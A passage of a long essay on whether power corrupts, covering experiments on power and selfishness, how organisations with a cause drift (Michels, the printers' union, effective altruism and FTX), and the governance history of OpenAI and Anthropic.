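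Giurge and colleagues also found a sign that power can affect how people think. Between learning their role and dividing the money, leaders answered questions about unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. Those with three followers scored about seven points lower on a 100-point measure of principled reasoning (the average was 39). Whether this made them act more selfishly is less clear, because the link between reasoning and behaviour appeared in some statistical models but not others.

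### Whether character protects anyone

Other experiments support the view that power reveals character. *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, 2001) compared people who feel responsible for others' needs with people who treat relationships as an exchange of benefits. The researchers used words and objects associated with power to bring it to participants' minds. When participants then divided work between themselves and an absent person, those who felt responsible for others took on more of it, while those who saw relationships as an exchange left more for the other person.

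*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) measured "moral identity", meaning how much being caring, fair and so on matters to people's sense of themselves. In the experiment, as described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some of the 102 undergraduates wrote about a time when they had felt powerful and the others wrote about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points gave a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took 5.5.

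This is encouraging, but remembering power is different from having it, and studies that use this method have a poor record. In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis warn that participants in many power experiments can guess what the researchers expect and may act accordingly. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in two of them the standard techniques for making people feel powerful failed to do so. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated a 113-person experiment with 295 people. They did not find the original effect of power on boldness, and only partly reproduced its effect on stereotyping.

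Evidence has also weakened for the idea that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view. FORRT's public database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 2006 study *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, which found no evidence for the effect. A 2025 replication with 265 people, which FORRT lists under *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless groups. Lammers and colleagues partly defend the memory technique, arguing that it depends on how easily people can recall having had power. That may be true, but it would still mean that the technique often fails.

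DeCelles and colleagues found that a moral identity protects people from being corrupted by power, while Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty does not. Both could be right, since moral identity and honesty are different traits. But the Bendahan result is safer to rely on because the leaders in that study had real power over other people's money.

### Bolder, and better when watched

The largest review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey and colleagues, October 2025), combined 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants. It found that people with more power tended to pay more attention to rewards, feel more positive emotion and act with less inhibition. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Tyler Sabey said that power "is like caffeine" because it strengthens what would normally be there. Powerful people in the reviewed studies were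 more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and take risks.

*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) reached a similar result from 245 samples. Power correlated weakly and almost equally with constructive assertive behaviour, such as sharing knowledge (0.21), and with the destructive kind, such as dishonesty (0.19). Many of the studies measured people who already felt powerful, so those studies cannot show whether power caused the behaviour.

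*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) covers only power that researchers had induced, using 106 results from 14,871 people. On average, power had no significant effect on helpfulness or generosity. But when other people could see what participants did, power made them more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. When nobody could see, the estimated effect was a decrease of 0.37 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that specified whether behaviour was visible, and the published table has several errors of sign, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that powerful people do some of their good deeds because others are watching.

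### Mayors who could not run again

Mayors in Brazil may serve only two terms in a row, so first-term mayors have a reason to please voters that second-term mayors lack. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used government audits to measure how much public money each mayor had misappropriated. Mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not.

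Both groups of mayors held the same office with the same powers, so the difference is hard to explain by power alone. Selection does not easily explain it either, because voters had already had a chance to remove the worst of the second-term mayors. But those mayors had also been in office longer, and time in power might have changed them. The gap was wider where people had less access to information, which counts somewhat against that explanation, since it is not obvious why local information should matter if years in office simply made mayors greedier. The wider gap is easier to explain if mayors behave well when somebody can catch them, because re-election should then matter most where little else restrains them.

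Voters punish corruption when they hear about it. Brazil's government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, so *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) could compare those audited before an election with those audited afterwards. The audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station.

The mayors' behavior is evidence against the claim that secure power improves people, although they still had money to gain and a ruler with a superintelligence might not. It also shows a drawback of term limits, which stop anyone from holding office forever but remove one reason to behave well in the final term.

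### If abusers are likelier to win

Suppose that 100 people want power and 10 of them would abuse it. If those 10 are each five times as likely to gain power as each of the other 90, they make up 50 / (50 + 90), or about 36%, of those who gain it. If they are nine times as likely, they make up half. In general, if a share *p* of candidates would abuse power and they are *k* times as likely as the others to win it, their share among power-holders is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

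Nobody has measured the multiplier *k*, and it probably varies with who gives out the power. *How norm violations shape social hierarchies* combines 14 studies with 1,704 participants and finds that high-ranking people were less willing than low-ranking people to give power to rule-breakers. A ruthless candidate might therefore do better with a crowd than with a hiring committee. *k* should also be higher where winning requires things that decent people won't do.

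Cotra treats selection as a reason for good people to seek power. One of her commenters applied the argument to a single person who does not fully know their own character, and concluded that one should not seek power. The commenter imagines having a 10% chance of being "evil" and a 5% chance of gaining power. If the evil version of oneself is much more likely to succeed, then the chance that one is evil, given that one gains power, is perhaps 30–50%. Those figures imply that the evil version is roughly four to nine times as likely to succeed.

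Someone's confidence in their own good intentions is weak evidence that this does not apply to them, because would-be abusers are often confident too. Suppose that 10% of candidates would become abusers, and that 80% of those feel sure of their intentions, as do 95% of decent candidates. Learning that a candidate feels sure then lowers the chance that they are an abuser only to about 9%. If abusers are five times as likely to win, they make up 36% of all power-holders and 32% of confident ones. Confidence would be much better evidence if abusers seldom felt it. A long record of giving up advantages when nobody was looking would also be better evidence, though other people would have trouble checking it.

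The commenter's conclusion still doesn't quite follow, because someone else may fill the office instead. If that person comes from the same pool of candidates, they are also 36% likely to be an abuser, so staying out doesn't reduce the risk of abuse. If the position would not otherwise exist, a 36% chance of abuse makes creating it harmful on average when an abuser does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a decent holder does good.

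The warning also causes a problem if only conscientious people heed it. If half of the 90 decent candidates withdraw and all 10 abusers stay, abusers make up about 53% of the winners instead of 36%. It would be better for conscientious people to stand and accept limits that would restrain them if they had misjudged themselves.

### How the powerful lose touch

People with power can also do harm while their aims stay exactly as they were, because they stop finding out when they are wrong.

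Cotra observes that people around a powerful person want things from that person and want to keep their favor, which distorts what the powerful person believes. Praise becomes less reliable, because those who offer it may be hoping for a job or a grant. Even a powerful person who knows this may be unable to tell which compliments are sincere.

Bad news then gets filtered. Wei and Jiao found that people with less power were more likely to stay silent, withdraw and comply, with a correlation of about 0.24. In a large organisation, this can matter even if nobody lies. If each of four layers of management passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, only about 41% reaches the top, though each employee who left something out may have thought it was too minor to mention.

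Power-holders may also discount the information that does reach them. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which powerful people ignored advice and were overconfident. In Kipnis's study, supervisors without formal powers were almost three times as likely as those with them to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Bosses who think people work hard only because of their authority may see their workers' success as proof of good leadership. However, MacLellan describes an experiment in which people playing professors remembered more about an email exchange than people playing students did, possibly because they felt more responsible for it.

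Self-justification makes it easier for powerful people to dismiss the criticism they still receive. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* cites a study in which powerful participants condemned other people's cheating more than powerless ones did but cheated more themselves. Participants whose power seemed illegitimate instead judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. These results, like many in this field, need replicating. If they replicate, believing that one deserves power removes a useful source of doubt, and people who seek power for a good cause are especially likely to believe they deserve it.

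Another of Cotra's commenters describes a self-justification that particularly tempts well-meaning people. They make compromises to gain influence and plan to make up for them later by using that influence for something important, but there is always a reason to wait for a more important occasion. The commenter's example is Republican politicians who, by this account, privately considered Donald Trump unfit for office but kept quiet so that they could act at a more crucial moment, which for most of them never came. This excuse is persuasive because waiting is sometimes right. One defence is to write down in advance what would justify using the influence and show it to someone who will ask about it later.

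These habits reinforce each other. A leader who has heard little criticism finds the next critic unreasonable and reacts badly, and employees who see this become more careful about what they say. This can happen even when the leader sincerely wants to hear the truth.

### From the laboratory to advanced AI

In some ways, the leaders in the money experiments resemble people who control advanced AI. Their followers could not refuse them, dismiss them or find out who they were, which is unusual in politics. The most consistent result, that people act more selfishly when they have more ways to enrich themselves, also seems relevant, because obedient AI would give its controller far more options than any ruler has had. If people with power behave better when others can see them, replacing their human staff with AI would weaken that check, because far fewer people would see what they do.

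Most other features are different. The student leaders had no rivals, no staff and no cause to serve, and those in Bendahan and colleagues' longer experiment earned about $35 to $98. Taking extra points at the expense of an anonymous fellow student is a fairly ordinary kind of selfishness. The experiments provide little evidence about a person who would never steal but is sure that everyone would be better off under a particular plan for the future. The danger might also be smaller than they suggest, since anonymity protected selfish leaders from their classmates' disapproval, while a company founder has a reputation to lose.

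Advanced AI might either end a leader's isolation or make it complete. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it could deliver bad news that a frightened employee would hide. But if rulers choose flattering AI, as cousin_it expects, its flattery would be harder to escape than that of humans. Human flatterers eventually disagree with one another or leave and talk to the press, while a leader could have a million copies of the same model.

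Laboratory power probably differs from real power most in how long people hold it. The student leaders made at most fifteen decisions in a single session, which is too short for anyone to gather people who depend on them or forget what life was like before. A Brazilian mayor has at most eight years in office, and auditors and courts are still in place at the end.

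## Whether groups with a cause come to serve themselves

A group can drift, gradually moving from its stated aims towards its own interests, even if every member keeps the aims they joined with. Ordinary decisions about whom to hire, whom to believe and how to raise money can cause this, whereas a person drifts only through some change of mind or character.

### Drift without selfishness

Suppose a charity has to fill a post that calls for discretion. The safest candidate is someone the staff already trust, and people tend to trust those who went to similar universities, read the same books and have the same friends. Each hire made this way is defensible, but after twenty of them the staff are much more alike than the people who could have done the work.

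Members who doubt the group's approach also tend to leave sooner. Suppose 30 of 100 members are doubters, and each year a fifth of the doubters leave but only a tenth of the others. If the newcomers who replace them have the same mix of views as those who stay, doubters make up about 19% of the group after five years and 12% after ten, even though nobody has changed their mind. The people who remain hear mostly from one another, and their agreement starts to feel like confirmation. But if ten colleagues believe something because they all read it in the same book, their agreement is very little evidence beyond the book itself.

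A group with a cause needs money and staff to pursue it, so the group's survival is a means to that cause. A director who softens a report to avoid upsetting a donor may reason that the programme would close without the donor, and may be right. But if the director makes the same choice every time, the group behaves as if its cause were its own survival.

People who know the field well are best placed to notice if a group with a cause has come to serve itself. But most of them work in the field, so their next grant may come from the people they would be criticising.

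Growth can make a group more likely to serve itself. One commenter on effective altruism's expansion pointed out that when members say "we" should gain power, most of it goes to the members who want it most. A group that grows tenfold in this way differs from the original in more than size.

### Michels and the socialist parties

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account of this process in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book on political parties. Michels had stood for parliament as a candidate of the German Social Democratic Party, which wanted to make Germany democratic and said it ran itself democratically. He argued that a small group of officials ran the party, much as in the conservative parties it opposed.

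His explanation starts with the fact that ten thousand members can't meet every time something needs deciding, so they choose delegates. At first the delegates serve the members. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, a negotiator could not discuss wages with employers without written authority signed by every member, and some English unions chose their delegates by lot. But as the work gets harder, members want delegates who understand the law and speak well, so the organisation starts to pay and train them. The German party opened a school for officials in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labour movement or found jobs in it straight afterwards, and the other 40 had to go back to manual work.

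Paid officials soon become hard to replace. They know the party's business, control its newspapers and are practised at winning over meetings. They can also threaten to leave. When a critic proposed new rules for a German workers' association in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, said he would resign unless members protected him from such friction, and they expelled the critic. Officials who felt less secure could call their opponents incompetent or demagogues, or require them to publish only in journals that the leadership controlled.

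Hugo Drochon emphasises in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy* that Michels thought party leaders had the best intentions. But the party paid their wages, and they no longer lived like the workers they represented. They gradually came to put the party's survival ahead of anything the members wanted. Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their principles seemed to require it. Opposing the war would have endangered the parties.

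Michels overstated the tendency when he called it a law and summed it up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." As Drochon notes, Michels counted any separation between leaders and followers as a failure of democracy, so no large organisation could have passed his test. Michels's mentor, Max Weber, rejected his claim that power is always conservative and gave the Jacobins of the French Revolution as a counterexample. The branch Michels knew best was also a small one in the university town of Marburg, where many members were printing workers who deferred to the educated men whose books they printed.

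Michels himself accepted two partial remedies, better education and competition between rival sets of leaders. He compared democracy to the treasure in a fable about a dying peasant who tells his sons that treasure is buried in their field. The sons never find it, but their digging improves the soil.

### The printers' union

The main counterexample is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union founded in 1852. The sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed more than 400 of its members for *Union Democracy* (1956), their study of it. AcaWiki's entry on the book describes it as an extended rebuttal of Michels. By his account, a few entrenched officials should have controlled such a large, old union. Instead, two active political parties competed for its offices.

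The book traces this partly to the union's origins. Existing local unions had founded it, and they valued their autonomy, so the central office never controlled everything. Each of the two parties then watched the other and was always willing to expose its misconduct. Leaders and members came from similar backgrounds, which made it harder for officials to become a separate class. Printers also had many friends in the trade, so they could talk about union politics without relying on officials for news.

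Lipset, Trow and Coleman agreed with Michels that all organisations have oligarchic tendencies. The printers' union is enough of an exception to refute a law of oligarchy, but its circumstances were unusual, and a single case can't show how often groups escape the tendency. The case is most useful for showing what to look for in other groups, especially information sources that the leaders do not run and organised rivals who can replace those leaders.

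Elections in the printers' union protected only its members, which is reasonable because the union existed to defend their wages. Effective altruists say they act for other people, including the very poor and future generations. Their movement could become as democratic as the printers' union and still neglect those people, because they would have no vote.

### Who pays and who works

Michels thought parties end up under the control of a few leaders. Effective altruism roughly starts out that way, since its members do not elect its leaders and it relies heavily on a few very rich donors. *How democratic is effective altruism really*, written by a former insider, still defends many of the movement's ideas but objects to its growing reliance on large donors and its resistance to dissent.

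*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists the main funders of research on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. The largest grants came from Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up. By December 2021, it had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophes. Elon Musk, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin also gave money. Some donors also advised the institutes they funded.

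Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and moral philosophers dominated its senior ranks. Cremer and Kemp called the field elitist, by which they meant that it had influence over decisions and that random selection from the population would be very unlikely to produce such a group.

These figures show that a few donors mattered a great deal, but they are five years old and include some AI grants that didn't concern existential risk, so they can't show what share of AI safety work each donor funds now. The 2025 evidence on staffing is mostly anecdotal, such as Joe Carlsmith's admission that his move to Anthropic added to the concentration of safety-minded people there. That concentration matters for criticism as well as research, because someone who offends both a major funder and a major employer has few other places to find money or work.

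Shared background has a different effect in effective altruism than it had among the printers. The printers' leaders resembled the members they answered to. Effective altruism's leaders also resemble its members, but neither the leaders nor the members have much in common with most of the people their decisions could affect.

### The paper and its reception

Cremer and Kemp objected mainly to the values behind the study of existential risk. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. Its followers hope for a future with vast numbers of happy, technologically enhanced people and count failure to reach it as a catastrophe. The field's original definition of existential catastrophe covers not only extinction but also a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology, and Cremer and Kemp thought few people would agree with that.

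They also thought such values affected policy. Their example was *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the coming century but recommends researching how to make advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping it. They wanted researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from which futures are best, state their moral assumptions, and learn from established fields such as disaster research. Above all, they wanted a more varied field, with citizens' assemblies and the wider public judging its policy proposals.

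Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published text was version 28, and more than twenty people had reviewed it. Many reviewers engaged with it generously, but others, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that the reviewers who identified most with effective altruism reacted worst. They admitted they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

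The funders denied this. One grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors in his decisions, and another said that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found the movement, apologised to the authors for what they had gone through and offered to help fund serious criticism.

These were good replies, and nothing suggests they were insincere. But the episode shows that a donor can discourage criticism without threatening anyone. People whose institute depends on one donor will guess what that donor wants, and cautious people will assume the donor dislikes criticism. They are doing something similar to Philip Pettit's slave, who studies his master's moods, though the slave is in a much worse position.

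Critics also doubted that the promise would mean much in practice. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a 2023 post, argues that grantmakers have very similar backgrounds and opinions and seldom fund deep criticism. Other members reported that anyone who contradicted the movement's main positions risked being told they had "poor epistemics", meaning they reasoned badly. This accusation is a milder version of what Michels's officials said about their opponents.

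Some of the paper's critics sincerely thought its reasoning was poor. One reader found it polemical and far too broad, and complained that it dismissed the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones without presenting the case for it. The reader also said it ignored how hard it would be to include future generations in a democratic process. The same reader agreed that a field is in terrible shape if people lose funding for good criticism, but thought it proper for them to lose it for bad criticism. That is right in principle, but the people who decide which criticism is bad usually hold the views under attack.

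### Cremer's list

After the funders invited criticism, Cremer sent them *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of changes to the movement's institutions. She was fairly sure about some of them:

- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers
- public lists of each institution's funders, and detailed reports of conflicts of interest in grant-making
- a 50% cut within five years in each institution's reliance on the movement's own donors, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good
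- collective decisions on grants within five years, after trials with small sums
- a yearly vote on members' worries about the central organisations, which would promise in advance to address the most pressing ones

The trials would combine expert advice with public deliberation and voting, and randomly chosen members would review the decisions of an existing grants committee. She was less sure about other ideas, such as giving good journalists full access and creating a separate foundation with a guaranteed minimum budget to investigate the movement.

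The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) links to a reply titled *The EA community does not own its donors' money*. The title is a fair objection to collective grant-making, since donors might give less if a random group of members controlled the spending, but it doesn't apply to whistleblower protection or conflict-of-interest reports. In *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, another member supported Cremer's recommendations and warned that professional recruiters could become an "apparatchik class", a worry similar to Michels's. To prevent this, the post suggests connecting recruitment to direct work, so that recruiters stay closer to the tasks they recruit for.

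### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and MacAskill advised FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund. According to Blunt, the fund committed $160 million to causes including organisations that MacAskill was or had been affiliated with. American regulators accused Bankman-Fried of defrauding investors of $1.8 billion.

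The fraud is not evidence of drift, because Bankman-Fried committed it at his own company and may have been equally reckless before he was rich. The movement's attitude to him beforehand is more relevant. Critics within the movement later reported that someone had posted a comment on its forum giving well-supported reasons to be wary of him, that readers had voted it down heavily, and that its author had eventually deleted it. The reaction to one comment is limited evidence, but it is what one would expect from people who depend on a donor and mostly hear from others who do too.

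Blunt finds an earlier sign of trouble in the movement's spending. Its first members were frugal. By the summer of 2022, MacAskill was telling *The New Yorker* that he worried about a shift towards the culture of a well-funded multinational. A charity where he was a trustee bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, with £17 million from Open Philanthropy. Supporters said a proper headquarters would generate ideas and do more good in the long run. They may have been right, but the same argument could justify almost any comfort. Blunt thinks the old frugality had restrained the movement's use of power and that arguments about effectiveness gradually weakened it.

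After FTX collapsed, many effective altruists concluded that they should take ordinary moral rules more seriously. One forum writer replied that people under pressure are good at reinterpreting rules. A rule against misusing customers' money leaves room for argument about what counts as misuse, and beforehand nobody would have written one precise enough to stop Bankman-Fried. Like Blunt, the writer thought institutions deserved attention as well as character.

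The movement changed less than these critics wanted. Cremer, who posts as CarlaZoeC, wrote that MacAskill now believed he had been wrong to treat reform as a low priority. She was annoyed that it had taken a collapse to change his mind, though she thought it would be ridiculous to blame him alone. When Blunt wrote his essay, effective altruist organisations had not adopted Cremer's proposals for more democracy, whistleblower protection and internal checks. In 2024, members noted that Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed several of the main organisations, had started to separate them, but that much of the funding still came from the same source. The head of Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, said he had spent about 40% of the previous year and a half trying to reform the movement and had found very little interest among its leaders. By then he thought the movement did more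 harm than good, so his account is not neutral.

Cremer's proposals would probably not have exposed the fraud, since they covered staff at charities, not at FTX. But relying less on the movement's own donors would have limited the damage. FTX's money came from inside the movement, and Cremer's 50% target would have counted it that way, though it could easily have passed for diversification because it did not come from Open Philanthropy.

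### The case for the defence

Much of this behaviour is normal and useful. A group that debated at every meeting whether AI is dangerous would get little done. As one of the paper's readers pointed out, nobody is shocked when an animal welfare foundation prefers applicants who care about animals. Trade unions and churches also favour their own members. Research on existential risk also needed funders when few others were interested, and a billionaire's grant can support good work.

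Influence does not prove self-interest either. Cremer and Kemp mention that a report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, but this may only mean that existential risk researchers had a good argument. Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field would not consider stopping dangerous technology, which is less true of AI safety than it was. Some AI safety organisations now campaign to halt the development of superintelligence, which people who only wanted to be close to power would be unlikely to do.

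The movement corrects itself in public more than Michels's party did. Much of the criticism in this section appeared on its own forums, and 80,000 Hours publicly backed away from its replaceability argument. The movement deserves some credit for this, but hosting criticism is much easier for an organisation than giving up money or control because of it.

Some members also deny that the AI safety community is a single group. Lightcone's head said he had urged outsiders to reconsider their ties with effective altruism and had tried, within reasonable bounds, to get the movement to shut down. Richard Ngo answered that such divisions look enormous to insiders but small to everyone else, just as the differences between Episcopalians and Baptists look small to an atheist.

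Both descriptions can be accurate, and *Union Democracy* suggests why the rivalry could be healthy. But the printers' parties competed for members' votes, while AI safety groups compete largely for donors' money. By members' accounts, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped Open Philanthropy from recommending any grants to Lightcone. Donors are entitled to do that, but a faction they can defund is a weaker check than one that only voters can remove.

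### How to tell drift from steady purpose

Faithful and drifting groups do many of the same things, so most of a group's activities are weak evidence of which kind it is. Suppose an observer thinks a group is equally likely to be drifting or faithful, and that 90% of drifting groups and 80% of faithful ones hire mostly from their own circle. Learning that the group does so raises the probability of drift only from 50% to 53%. If 80% of drifting groups and 30% of faithful ones keep a failing programme going, learning that the group does this would raise the probability from 50% to 73%.

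It is easiest to tell whether a group still serves its cause when the cause conflicts with the group's own interests. An AI safety organisation might find that a government institute now does the same work better, or that a rival has a more promising plan. Closing its programme or sending its donors to the rival would be good evidence that it still serves its cause. It is a bad sign if the reasons for a policy keep changing while the same people benefit from it. Outsiders can judge this more easily if the group says in advance what would make it abandon a strategy.

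Using random reviewers, as Cremer proposes, could test whether grantmakers' shared background distorts their decisions, especially if some reviewers came from outside the movement. If the reviewers would have funded roughly the same projects, the grantmakers' shared background does little harm.

Funders could also use their own records to find out whether criticism damages careers, by comparing applicants who had published serious criticism of the movement with equally able applicants who had not. The funders' usual reviewers would be a poor choice to judge which applicants were equally able, because many of them hold the views the critics attacked.

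## What happened at AI companies founded to keep AI safe

AI companies founded to keep AI safe often have to choose between safety and their own interests, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious test cases. The founders of both companies feared what other people would do with advanced AI and doubted that their own good intentions would be enough. They made promises and set up boards to hold themselves to their aims once they had more power and more to lose.

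### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. This was the replacement argument, but when the two men founded OpenAI with several researchers that December, they added a competitor to Google without replacing any existing developer.

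OpenAI began as a nonprofit that publicly promised to encourage its researchers to publish. Within weeks, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, privately told the other founders that they should share less as they got closer to powerful AI, and Elon Musk agreed. The company later stopped publishing the details of its best models, dropping a promise that the founders had expected to drop almost from the start.

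By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. That September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, also on behalf of their co-founder Greg Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He said that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create one, so it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since Altman's stated reasons kept changing.

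OpenAI's founders discussed with unusual frankness whether they could trust one another with power. Musk refused to keep funding OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. The others had stopped him from controlling the company, but they still needed money, as well as rules that would also restrain whoever ran it next.

### The charter and the profit cap

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never invoked this promise. Because OpenAI judges which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, nobody can prove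 that it should have. The promise has had no visible effect on how hard the company competes.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead.

The nonprofit gains from this change if OpenAI becomes one of the world's biggest companies, but loses if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, which was the outcome that had led the founders to want a cap. For example, if investors had put in $10 billion, all with a cap of 100 times, they could receive at most $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get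 $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. This example ignores the lower caps on later investors and the nonprofit's right to more shares if the price rises enormously.

OpenAI made this change openly. Altman said a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many good AGI companies.

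### The board that used its power

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive and did not answer to investors. On 17 November 2023 it fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft.

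Employees who can refuse are normally a check on the people at the top. At OpenAI, they protected a chief executive from the directors whose job was to check him. Many may have thought the board was wrong, and the board explained itself badly. But they also had money at stake, because a pending sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

It is still unclear how much the firing had to do with safety. Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. According to OpenAI's summary of an independent law firm's review, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence came from one colleague, and Sutskever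 had not checked all of it with the other people involved.

In the paper Gioino's article discusses, the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's directors to those of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried thinks both boards achieved the opposite of what they wanted. At OpenAI, the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he remained chief executive.

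That is a fair description of the outcome, but two companies are too few to show that such boards usually backfire. OpenAI's board may have failed because it could remove its chief executive but had no power over the staff and investors the company depended on.

### What the nonprofit kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan. After talks with them and objections from civic groups, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed a different restructuring that October.

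The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thinks the removal matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He worries more that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and that Altman selected the current board. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms when it wants to sell shares to the public.

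OpenAI remained under nonprofit control as promised, at least formally. Its leaders had wanted to change this, but public officials' legal authority over the company's assets prevented them. The directors in 2023 had a clearer right to act but no comparable means of enforcing their decision.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk sought up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the nonprofit, the dismissal of both men, and an end to the for-profit company.

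Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. She said the evidence for this finding was so strong that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The jury ruled only on timing and did not decide his allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

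The evidence remains useful. In a ruling that January, the judge quoted private notes Brockman had made in November 2017. Brockman wrote that he did not want to tell Musk the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the notes selectively. At the trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Musk is a poor champion of the original mission, though, because the same emails show him asking for control and he now owns a competing AI company. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the case a tactic to slow down a rival, which Musk denied.

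The documents suggest that at least some founders doubted the nonprofit promise while donors were relying on it. This fits the explanation that they needed money to compete, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they sincerely kept the promise until competition forced them to abandon it.

### How Anthropic tried to do better

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more attention to safety. They could learn from OpenAI's problems and chose the new company's structure deliberately. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

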